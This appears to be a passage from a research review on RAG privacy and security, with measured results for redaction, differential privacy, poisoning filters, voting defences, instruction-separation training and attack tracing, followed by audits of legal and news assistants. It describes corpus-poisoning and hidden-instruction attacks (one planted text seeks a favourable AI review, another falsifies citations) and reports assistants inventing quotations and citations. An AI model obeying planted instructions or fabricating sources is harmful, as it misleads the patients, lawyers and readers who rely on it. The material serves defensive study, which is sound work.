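Redaction can remove personal details from the documents before indexing or from the answer afterward. Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared the two approaches in *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, using 300 news articles, 300 Enron emails and 200 court cases. GPT-4o-mini summarized each document and listed the personal information in it. A judge model then scored leakage from 0 (none) to 100. The researchers measured usefulness by how similar in meaning each summary was to the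 original summary, where 1 is identical.

| Method | Applied to | Leakage: news, emails, court cases | Similarity: news, emails, court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete details | Documents | 8, 31, 40 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.82 |
| Delete details | Answer | 23, 38, 57 | 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 |
| Replace with invented details | Documents | 14, 30, 34 | 0.60, 0.74, 0.79 |
| Replace with invented details | Answer | 11, 18, 26 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.75 |

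Deleting private details from the documents leaked less than deleting them from the answer, with little loss of meaning. Bodea and colleagues report a much larger loss on a second measure, which counts shared wording, but that measure is biased toward editing a finished summary rather than writing a new one. Replacing private details with invented ones worked better in the answer, but this is risky in a clinic because a reader could mistake a false date or name for a real one.

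All the methods in the table missed some personal information. Redaction software also looks mainly for names, dates and places, but people can recognize a patient without them. A rare diagnosis and a mention that the patient lives in a car may be enough.

### Differential privacy and synthetic records

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a system's output. The system, M, adds randomness so that for any two corpora D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs S,

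Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a patient's record can make any output at most 2.7 times as likely. At ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little.

The randomness makes answers worse. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) tested one such method with GPT-2, an early language model, on the Enron emails. The table shows perplexity (lower means the model predicts text better) and the number of leaks under repeated questioning.

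| System | Perplexity | Leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3.31 | 0 |
| Retrieval without protection | 2.87 | 13 |
| Retrieval, ε = 1 | 42.17 | 0 |
| Retrieval, ε = 5 | 4.22 | 0 |
| Retrieval, ε = 10 | 2.96 | 0 |
| Retrieval, ε = 20 | 2.83 | 2 |

At the two strictest privacy budgets, the system did worse than it would have without any documents. At ε = 10 it was useful and leaked nothing, but the privacy guarantee at that budget is so weak that this result shows only that the attack failed. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that using the method carelessly can also lead to more invented answers, and proposes giving the model only keywords chosen by a differentially private method.

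Each answer also uses up some of the privacy budget. Ten answers at ε = 1 can add up to 10. *Private-RAG* (2025) sets one budget for a series of questions and tracks how much of it each record has used. According to Liu and colleagues, it answered hundreds of questions at a total of about 10, whereas adding up the budget for each answer would have given about 1,000. But it permanently stops using records whose budgets run out, so a patient's form could drop out of the search.

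*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes another option, replacing the private corpus with synthetic records. *ScoreShield* (2026) explains that if the software that writes these records is differentially private, it uses the privacy budget once and users can then ask unlimited questions. Without differential privacy, a synthetic record may still resemble a real one too closely.

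Neither differential privacy nor synthetic data suits a clinician who asks for one patient's PHQ-9 score. Differential privacy prevents an answer from depending entirely on one patient's record, as this one must, and synthetic records don't describe real patients. Both methods are better suited to questions about groups, such as how many patients report poor sleep.

### Privacy and usefulness in medical answers

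In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured privacy and clinical usefulness together. They added invented sensitive details, such as homelessness or a mental illness, to published case reports and wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those details. The benchmark has 2,938 cases, including a test set of 738. GPT-5-mini scored usefulness from 0 to 5, and a smaller model checked whether each answer revealed any of the added details.

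| Model | Protection | Usefulness | Answers with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | None | 4.89 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | Privacy instruction | 4.88 | 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 4.71 | 89.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Privacy instruction | 4.60 | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 | None | 4.54 | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 | Privacy instruction | 4.48 | 85.6% |
| Med42-v2-8B | None | 3.87 | 85.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Differential privacy for each token | 3.03 | 31.3% |
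| Med42-v2-8B | Further training | 4.25 | 50.5% |

A privacy instruction reduced usefulness only slightly but had no effect on Qwen. Of the methods in the table, differential privacy prevented the most leaks, but it made Med42, a medical model, much less useful. Further training improved both privacy and usefulness scores, but the training cases came from the same benchmark as the test cases, so the gain may be smaller on real records.

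Limiting answer length worked better than any of these. When the researchers also restricted GPT-5-nano to 100 words, leaks fell from 54.6% to 14.8%, while usefulness fell only from 4.88 to 4.53. The true effect may be larger, because the leak checker missed many leaks in long answers. In a sample of 50 GPT-5-nano answers, it flagged 28%, while human raters flagged 41% on average. For Qwen, it flagged too many, 80% compared with the raters' 41%. The benchmark is therefore unreliable for judging which model leaks least.

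The benchmark also counts a detail as leaked no matter who asks. In one of the paper's examples, a patient lives in a car and cannot refrigerate an injected drug. A nurse planning the patient's discharge may need to know this, while a receptionist does not. Shorter answers reduce unnecessary disclosure to both, but only a permission check lets the system tell the nurse and withhold the detail from the receptionist.

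## Tests and proofs of defences

Permission checks control who can read a document, but they do not help if the document is false or contains a hidden instruction. A poisoned leaflet at the clinic would pass these checks because anyone may read the leaflets. Other defences can act when a document enters the corpus, when the retriever selects it, when the model reads it, when the assistant takes an action, or after somebody notices a wrong answer.

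Research on attacks focuses on different stages from research on defences. Xu and colleagues sorted 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers by the stage at which each attack or defence mainly acts.

| Stage | Attack papers | Defense papers |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus, before any search | 42 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 5 | 12 |
| Retrieved passages in the context | 1 | 21 |
| Private records | 16 | 19 |

The imbalance at the corpus stage means that most defenses act only once the harmful document is already in the corpus. It does not mean that 38 attacks have no defense, since a filter at retrieval can still stop a document planted earlier. The exact ratio is uncertain because experts picked most of the reviewed papers from 552 eligible ones.

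### Control over what enters the corpus

The simplest defence is to have someone approve each document before the system indexes it. Provenance, a record of where a document came from and who changed it, lets people check that approval. When the practice manager approves a leaflet, software can attach a digital signature computed from its exact text. If anyone later changes even one digit in the opening hours, the signature no longer matches and the system can reject the file.

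Only two of the four corpus papers in the survey work this way. D-RAG spreads control over provenance and access among several parties, and *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptography to link each answer to its evidence. The other two trace harmful documents after an attack.

An experiment by Bin Munir and colleagues suggests how much it helps to keep planted documents out, although they did not test an approval step. Their undefended system retrieved 50 passages per question. The attack never succeeded with one planted passage per question, but with five it succeeded for 66% of the questions. A check that stopped four of the five passages planted for each question would therefore have prevented every success in that test. It would help less in a system that retrieves only a few passages, where Zhurekbay and colleagues often fooled recent models with a single planted text.

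Approval takes staff time and delays corrections. If the practice manager is away for a week, the assistant may keep giving patients the old Saturday hours, even without an attack. The method also assumes that nobody steals approvers' accounts and that approvers notice false statements, because a signature only proves who approved a text. An assistant that searches the open web can use this defence only if it is restricted to a list of trusted sites.

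### Filters that look for oddity

A filter at retrieval removes suspicious passages before the model receives them. An early idea was to catch garbled text by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. But attackers can use a language model to write their documents, and Bin Munir and colleagues point out that the result is often more fluent than genuine web pages. At the clinic, a perplexity filter might remove a badly scanned leaflet with the right hours and keep a fluent page with the wrong ones.

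Edemacu and colleagues looked for a different trace. A planted passage has to match the question and also support the attacker's answer, so it tends to be dense with words from both. Their system, FilterRAG, has a small language model draft an answer a from each retrieved passage d, then computes

Freq-Density = (number of times words in d match words in the question or in a) / (number of different words in d)

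Words count as matching if their meanings are close enough. If a passage has 50 different words and the matching ones occur 15 times in all, its density is 15/50 = 0.3. FilterRAG removes passages whose density is at or above a threshold, normally 0.2, so it would remove this one.

The table shows results for GPT-4 against PoisonedRAG. "Attacker's answer" is the share of replies that contained the wrong answer the attacker wanted, and "correct" is the share that contained the right one.

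| Dataset | Attacker's answer: no attack | Attacker's answer: attack | Attacker's answer: attack and filter | Correct: no attack | Correct: attack | Correct: attack and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.0% | 90.0% | 9.0% | 90.8% | 0% | 87.0% |
| MS MARCO | 5.0% | 82.4% | 9.0% | 85.1% | 17.3% | 84.0% |
| Natural Questions | 2.0% | 87.0% | 3.0% | 83.3% | 11.9% | 81.8% |

FilterRAG removed nearly all of the attack's effect and lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points, but these results depended heavily on the filter's threshold. On MS MARCO, lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate to 5% but cut accuracy to 62.4%, because the filter removed many genuine passages. Raising it to 0.3 let the attack succeed 20% of the time.

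The test was also favorable to the filter. Edemacu and colleagues arranged for each question to bring up two false and two clean passages, and the system kept two. A filter that found both false passages therefore always left two clean ones. They tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, an attack whose passages have the trait the filter measures. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines several measures in a small trained classifier and was usually a little more accurate, but its training examples imitated the same attack. FilterRAG needs an extra run of a small model for each retrieved passage, and they left the analysis of this added computation to future work.

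Genuine documents can have the same trait. Suppose a patient asks when the clinic opens on Saturday, and the corpus contains the notice "Saturday opening hours: the clinic opens at 9:00 on Saturday." The notice has nine different words. Counting only "Saturday" (twice), "clinic" and "9:00" gives a density of 4/9 = 0.44, more than double the threshold, so FilterRAG would remove the best source. A clinic would have to set its own threshold, and one high enough to keep short notices might also let planted documents through.

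### A filter with several checks

TRIS, the system Bin Munir and colleagues built, combines three checks, so a false passage has to pass all of them. A grouping check embeds the retrieved passages with a second embedding model, sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group. An overlap check removes passages whose opening words repeat too much of the question. A consistency check has a language model answer the question without any documents, then removes passages that strongly contradict that answer.

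The recommended setup uses the first two checks and runs the consistency check only when they disagree. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Accuracy under attack was 74%, 58% and 76%, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% without an attack. The largest gap, 16 points, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

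Testing the checks separately on Natural Questions showed where the protection came from.

| Checks in use | Attack success rate | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | none |
| Grouping | 33% | 0.013 seconds |
| Overlap | 4% | 0.008 seconds |
| Consistency | 68% | 2.9 seconds |
| Grouping and overlap | 3% | 0.012 seconds |
| All three, always on | 9% | 15.2 seconds |

The check that needed the least computation produced nearly all of the defence's effect. It looks for the way PoisonedRAG's passages are written, so the 3% is weak evidence about attacks that use differently written passages. Adding the consistency check to every question took over a thousand times as long and made the result worse, because it also removed genuine passages that differed from what the model had learned. The second embedding model made no clear difference, which the researchers reported as evidence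 against their own design.

The consistency check depends on the model already knowing the answer. Bin Munir and colleagues tested this with ten questions about events after the model's training data ended. The check returned no decision on any of them, and the other two checks removed all the planted passages. This failure is safe, but it means the consistency check would add nothing on a clinic's opening hours, which no model learned in training.

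The grouping check needs enough passages to form meaningful groups. The attack succeeded for 85 to 93% of the questions when the system retrieved only five passages, and results became stable with ten or more. Many assistants retrieve fewer than ten, and a small clinic may not have ten passages on a given subject.

Xu and colleagues see a general problem behind these results. Many filters rely on false documents looking unusual, having little support from other documents or forming a separate group, but newer attacks use fluent documents that fit the corpus. The researchers recommend judging documents instead by their provenance, their behavior across many questions or their measured influence on the answer. Defenses also often do worse against attackers who know how the defenses work, and few papers test for this. Only two of the survey's 56 defense papers deal with attacks on many unknown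 questions, and both focus mainly on protecting private records. The survey therefore includes no defense designed chiefly for an attack on a whole topic.

### Reading each passage separately

An isolation defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, for example by a vote. This limits what a single passage can do, without requiring anyone to recognize a bad one.

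Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the clinic's Saturday hours. Seven lead to the answer 9:00, one leads to 10:00, and two lead to "I don't know". An attacker who can replace any two passages does the most damage by replacing two of the seven with passages that support 10:00. The vote is then five to three, and 9:00 still wins. In general, if the winning answer has a votes, the runner-up has b, and the attacker replaces k passages, the worst outcome is a − k votes against b + k. The winner is therefore safe as long as

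a − k > b + k, which is the same as k < (a − b)/2.

Here (7 − 1)/2 = 3, so two replacements cannot change the winner, but three could produce a tie at four votes each. Planting passages in the corpus has the same effect as replacing them, because every planted passage that reaches the top ten pushes another one out.

Because this is proved rather than tested, it holds for any text the attacker might write, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. It also covers hidden instructions, because an instruction that takes over the model's reading of one passage changes only one vote.

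RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to real questions. People rarely word the same answer identically, so one version counts the keywords in the separate answers and keeps those with enough support. The paper's main measure is certified accuracy, the share of questions that the system provably answers correctly even if an attacker controls a fixed number of the retrieved passages. According to Xu and colleagues, this was 69 to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 31 to 38% on open ones. Open questions probably score lower because support for an answer can be split among different wordings, while multiple-choice answers fall into a few fixed options.

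Certified accuracy is a minimum, and an attacker could not exploit all of the other 62 to 69% of the open questions. The system gets some of them wrong even without an attack, and for others the margin is too small for the proof, although it may be that no actual attack would succeed.

The guarantee fails when true evidence is scarce. If one of the ten passages gives the Saturday hours and the other nine are irrelevant, the vote is one to zero. Half that margin, (1 − 0)/2, is 0.5, so the system cannot tolerate even one replacement, and two planted pages would outvote the true one. True evidence was often this scarce in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, nearly all the retrieved passages came from the attacker, so a vote would have chosen the wrong answer. Voting also does not protect against an honest mistake that appears on most of the pages.

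Isolation takes a lot of computation because the model has to process every passage separately. In Bin Munir and colleagues' comparison, RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, while their default setup needed one. Isolation can also prevent the model from combining facts. If one passage names the film an actor starred in and another names its director, neither passage alone answers a question about who directed the actor.

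It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy. In their main comparison, RobustRAG held the attack's success rate to 1% on HotpotQA but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. When they adjusted how much support a keyword needed and tested 30 questions, accuracy rose to 66.7% and the attack succeeded on 3.3%. Even the original setting reached 53.3% accuracy in the smaller test, and they could not explain the discrepancy. They had also replaced RobustRAG's method of finding keywords with a simpler one. Results can depend heavily on a defence's settings, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons in which the designers of one defence choose the settings for another.

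### Training models to separate instructions from data

When passages share a context, protection against instructions hidden in them depends on the model treating the passages as information. Yi and colleagues used their BIPIA benchmark to test two ways of encouraging this. One marks where outside content begins and ends, and the other reminds the model not to follow instructions inside it. Adding these measures to the prompt made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all. Training the models to respect the boundary brought the success rate close to zero. BIPIA provides 626,250 prompts for such training.

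This defence needs little extra computation while the assistant is running, but somebody has to train the model, and a clinic that rents a closed model depends on its supplier to do so. It relies on later attacks resembling the training examples. It also doesn't help when a page gives the wrong hours, because that page contains no instruction to ignore. Xu and colleagues list a separate group of methods that train models to discount misleading passages, but a model can discount a false claim only if something in its context or parameters contradicts it.

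A detector can look for hidden instructions instead. Wang and colleagues tested a published detector, DataSentinel, on contexts of about 11,000 words, and it flagged every one as malicious, including the harmless ones. When they ran it on only the three texts that most influenced the model's answer, false alarms fell to about 6%, and it missed between 0 and 21% of the attacks, depending on the type. Finding those texts took about 20 seconds and required a finished answer, so the assistant would have to hold back each answer until the check was over.

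### Limits on what the assistant may do

Since no filter or training method stops every attack, a developer can also limit the damage from attacks that succeed. The clinic's assistant could have permission to look up free appointments but not to cancel bookings. If patients need to cancel through the assistant, ordinary program code could hold each request until a receptionist confirms it. A hidden instruction might still cause the model to request a cancellation, but the calendar wouldn't change unless the receptionist confirmed it.

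The limit has to be in code outside the model. DINUM's *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026), a set of rules from the French government's digital directorate, requires this of AI agents that write government software. It says that security must never rest solely on instructions to the AI, and that agencies must take measures such as isolating the environment where an agent runs. Agents must also be unable to alter the logs, so that people can later find out what happened.

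These limits on actions are sensible, but they have less experimental evidence behind them than filters do. Xu and colleagues do not include them among their four groups of defenses, and they list agentic systems among the subjects that need more evaluation. Opus 4.6 resisted attacks better in a restricted coding environment than when it operated a computer screen, but the tasks differed, so the results do not measure the restriction's effect. A proper test would run the same assistant on the same attacks with and without a limit, and count harmful actions, completed tasks and requests for human approval.

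The last count matters because approval takes time and attention. A receptionist who confirms 60 ordinary cancellations a day may stop reading them and approve a malicious one too. Limits also work only if the remaining actions are harmless, and an assistant that can only answer questions can still give out the wrong hours or misexplain a PHQ-9 item. For a questionnaire, a useful limit would be to have code display the items and store the answers, so that retrieved text could not make the model reword an item or change an earlier answer.

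### Tracing and removing harmful documents

If a false answer gets through, the developer needs to find the document that caused it. One method is to remove one passage at a time and see whether the answer changes, but this fails when an attacker has planted several passages, because the others still produce the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found that a version of this method identified only 24% of the planted passages on Natural Questions. Asking the model to cite its sources identified 74%, but in another test it identified only 17% of the texts containing hidden instructions. A hidden instruction can also tell the model to cite the wrong source.

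AttnTrace uses attention weights, numbers inside the model that indicate how much each token of the answer draws on each earlier token. It scores each passage by averaging its five highest token weights. Several planted passages can split the model's attention between them, which lowers all their scores. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results. If 5 of 50 passages are false, a sample of 20 contains only two of them on average, so each false passage shares attention with fewer others and scores higher.

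When each question had five false passages, AttnTrace's top five results included 96% of them on Natural Questions, 95% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS MARCO. It took 6 to 9 seconds per answer. TracLLM, the best earlier method overall, found 79 to 89% and took 96 to 144 seconds. AttnTrace also found an instruction hidden in an 18,350-word academic paper to get a favorable AI review. The search took 36 seconds and ranked the section containing the instruction first.

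The attention weights of closed models are not public, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to trace the answers of larger models. They planted three texts per question, removed the five texts that AttnTrace ranked highest, and ran the attack again.

| Model that answered | Hidden instructions: before removal | Hidden instructions: after removal | False documents: before removal | False documents: after removal | False documents: no attack |
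|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 0% | 42% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 1% | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 59% | 3% | 42% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 3% | 51% | 11% | 3% |

The figures are attack success rates. Removal brought most of them down to about the level without an attack, which is a strong result for a tracing method without access to the closed models. But removing five texts when only three are harmful also removes at least two harmless ones. This hardly matters in a test, but in a clinic one of them could be the only leaflet about medication before surgery, so a person should review the list before deleting anything.

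Tracing starts only after somebody notices a bad answer, and Wang and colleagues assume that a user, a tester or a detector has already reported it. A patient sent to a closed clinic will probably complain, but someone whose PHQ-9 score is one point too low has no way of knowing. The developer must also have kept the passages the model received, because a new search might return different ones.

After AttnTrace identifies a page as the likely cause of an answer, a provenance record can show who added the page and what else that person added. Without the record, a clinic might delete one false leaflet and leave four others from the same source. After deleting the documents, the clinic would still have to rebuild the index and check any notes the assistant had saved from them.

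### Official advice and the evidence for it

On November 17, 2026, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published a security guide to RAG, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*. It covers confidentiality, integrity, availability and the risks of outside sources, including how systems access, select and use them. According to ANSSI, attackers have already used some of the published attacks. The guide's attention to the choice of sources is welcome because Xu and colleagues found the fewest defense papers for that stage.

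The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, ranks the top ten risks for all applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) announced a new edition in September, together with a standard for controlling agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency, where a system can do more than it should, rose from sixth to third.

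The ranking does not measure how often each problem occurs. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that injection kept first place although few incidents are known. Poisoning's fifth place does not mean that a clinic should worry about it less. Excessive agency poses little risk in an assistant that cannot take actions, but one false leaflet could mislead every patient who asks about its subject.

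Each entry on the list also includes countermeasures, such as guardrails and least privilege, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. A guardrail is a filter or check around the model, and least privilege means giving a system only the permissions it needs. *Securing RAG* (2025), an academic framework, also pairs each risk in the pipeline with countermeasures and existing security standards. Developers can use these pairings to identify defences to consider, but not to judge how well they work. The table compares the main advice with the tests.

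| Advice or subject | Where it appears | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails around the model | OWASP | Measured. With GPT-4, FilterRAG held one attack to 3–9%, and TRIS held it to 3–14% with an older model. |
| Choice of outside sources | ANSSI | Hardly measured. Four of 56 defense papers act on the corpus, and two of those trace documents after an attack. |
| Least privilege | OWASP | Sound in principle, but the RAG defense tests above did not measure it. |
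| No sole reliance on instructions to the AI | DINUM | Supported. In Guo and Wei's tests, telling models not to obey planted instructions was apparently not enough. |
| Traceable and reversible changes | DINUM, for software code | Tracing measured for documents. AttnTrace found 89–96% of false passages, but nobody tested a full recovery. |

The evidence on vector and embedding weaknesses concerns individual settings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ranking passages by cosine similarity instead of the dot product made two attacks much less successful. This change adds almost no overhead, but the attacks it weakened exploit the length of an embedding. It would not stop a well-written false page that matches the question in meaning.

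Most advice backed by measurements is about filters, because researchers can test a filter in an afternoon on a public set of questions. To test an approval process, they would need people to review a mix of genuine and false documents over several weeks, and would have to count how many false documents were approved and how many genuine updates were delayed. For a clinic with 40 leaflets, that experiment would be more informative than another test on Natural Questions.

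## Evidence from products in use

In laboratory studies, researchers choose the documents, the questions and usually the model. Companies that sell assistants keep most of these details secret, so outsiders have to judge the products by their answers, what developers choose to disclose, and the flaws that security researchers publish.

### Legal research tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested claims that some legal publishers made when they added RAG to their research tools, including promises that it would end invented facts. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters claimed that RAG had cut hallucinations in its Westlaw tool to nearly zero.

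The researchers assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions afterward to make the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 concerned law that had changed or differs between places, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into three products and judged every answer by hand. A separate rater who checked 48 answers agreed with the original rating 85% of the time.

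An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 words |
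| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% | 175 words |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often overall, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so rarely gave a complete answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not court decisions and statutes. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or misleading.

Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word, its 21% would have risen to about 31%. That is still well below Westlaw's 44%, so length probably explains only part of the difference.

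All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did when it had no documents. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, and the products had their own instructions and checks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval.

The 17 to 33% range also doesn't measure how often the tools err in a lawyer's daily work, because the researchers wrote many of the questions to probe known weaknesses. But the trick questions did not cause most of the errors. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise and less accurate on the kinds of questions lawyers actually ask.

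These results are now out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. The audit also covers the Westlaw tool, but Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results.

### Real citations that mislead

Some of the worst answers in the legal audit cited real cases but misstated what they held. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned the rule. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to a Supreme Court decision that had held the opposite. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed both errors. LexisNexis could still call such a citation hallucination-free in the narrow sense that the link led to a real document.

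Magesh and colleagues call an answer grounded only if its sources are valid law on the point. This is stricter than the usual meaning, under which an accurate summary of an overruled case counts as grounded. Their definition suits an audit because lawyers need current law.

Westlaw's tool also took claims from overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case Westlaw has flagged as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the citations also leaves readers without a source for the claims that most need checking.

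Auditors of a closed product usually can't see the retrieved passages, so they can't tell whether the retriever missed the right case or the model misinterpreted it.

### News answers in 2025

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries examined how general-purpose assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the work with the BBC. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 2,709 responses in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the responses in May and June 2025, using 30 questions that audiences had asked. Their journalists rated each response for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorializing.

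They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses, and at least a minor one in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's poor result reflects problems with its sourcing more than with its accuracy. The assistants had significant accuracy problems at nearly the same rate, in 18 to 22% of responses, so Gemini's result in the first column doesn't mean it was wrong twice as often as the others.

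The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to CBC News" but linked to other sites or to none. Journalists noted incorrect or unverifiable claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's responses, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU and BBC suggest that the request may have prompted these claims, so people who ask a question without naming a broadcaster might see fewer of them.

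Error rates also varied by subject. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had changed as the news developed, but in only 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. When asked who the pope was in May 2025, Copilot named Francis, even though the same answer said he had died in April.

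### Missing, false and unsuitable sources

In the news audit, 31% of responses had significant sourcing problems. The problems were quite different, and readers can spot some much more easily than others.

| Fault | Example from the news audit | What a reader finds by checking |
|---|---|---|
| No link | Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its responses | Nothing to check |
| Invented link | Assistants gave addresses on broadcasters' sites that did not exist | An error page |
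| Page lacks the claim | ChatGPT listed figures on China's exports, many of them absent from both cited sources | No sign of those figures |
| Page is out of date | Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing a BBC article from 2006 | Apparent confirmation, unless the reader notices the date |
| Page is satire | Perplexity used a humorous column to explain why people dislike Tesla | The claim, made as a joke |

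The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links to pages that don't support the claim being cited. Of the assistants' 1,053 responses that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. In one answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third.

Citations protect only the users who check them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Users who don't click through would not notice even a link that leads nowhere.

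The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included some that individual broadcasters had added. This fits what Joren and colleagues found in benchmarks.

Perplexity once treated missing evidence as a denial. When it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. The depression-scoring systems that recorded a 0 for every symptom a person hadn't mentioned made the same mistake.

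The journalists were qualified to judge these answers, but their employers have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organizations suing OpenAI over copyright. The audit also didn't include any summaries written by people, so it's hard to know how many "significant problems" the same journalists would have found in a colleague's work.

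### Have the answers improved?

The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants in December 2024. In the BBC's own data, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 responses to 37% of 237 six months later. That drop is unlikely to be chance, although the two rounds used somewhat different methods. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance.

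The BBC also switched from paid to free versions of several assistants between the rounds. If the free versions were weaker, the comparison understates the improvement.

No repeat of the full study seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures in July. The article also reports that 10% of people in a large survey now use chatbots for news. The audit tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash. All four companies have changed their products since then, so the 45% figure is not a reliable estimate of their current error rate.

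In a newer audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and, for the first report, marked the answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. They were also inconsistent about naming their sources.

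Full Fact's questions and scoring differ from those of the EBU and BBC, so the two audits can't show a trend. But because Full Fact repeats its questions daily, it can detect whether a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next, which a single round would miss. Handa and Azad saw the same kind of inconsistency in simulated conversations. A patient who asks the clinic's assistant about Saturday hours only once can't tell whether it would answer differently on another day.

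### What developers worry about

Audits cover products that outsiders can use, but many companies build RAG systems for their own staff. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) report interviews held between April and June 2025 with 13 people who had worked on such systems. The interviewees' companies ranged from small consultancies to large firms in banking software, media and medicine.

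Ten of the 13 people used RAG mainly to answer questions, for example from personnel documents, support tickets or software manuals. One had a chatbot that could also create tickets and start projects. Most of the systems were still prototypes, and 12 of the 13 rated theirs below level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale.

The researchers asked interviewees to rate the importance of twelve requirements on a scale up to 10. Data protection averaged 8.9, answer quality 8.7 and security 8.5. Ethics and bias came last at 5.6. One interviewee gave answer quality a 3 because RAG was a small part of a larger process and the company could throw away bad output. Security mattered more to the interviewees when people outside the company could use the system.

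The interviewees' security concerns differed from those of academic researchers. Five interviewees had struggled to control which users could see which documents. Others mentioned users who use conversation to bypass the model's restrictions, or who use the system to collect data about employees. The paper does not list planted documents or hidden instructions among their challenges, although most of the attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed concern tampering with the corpus.

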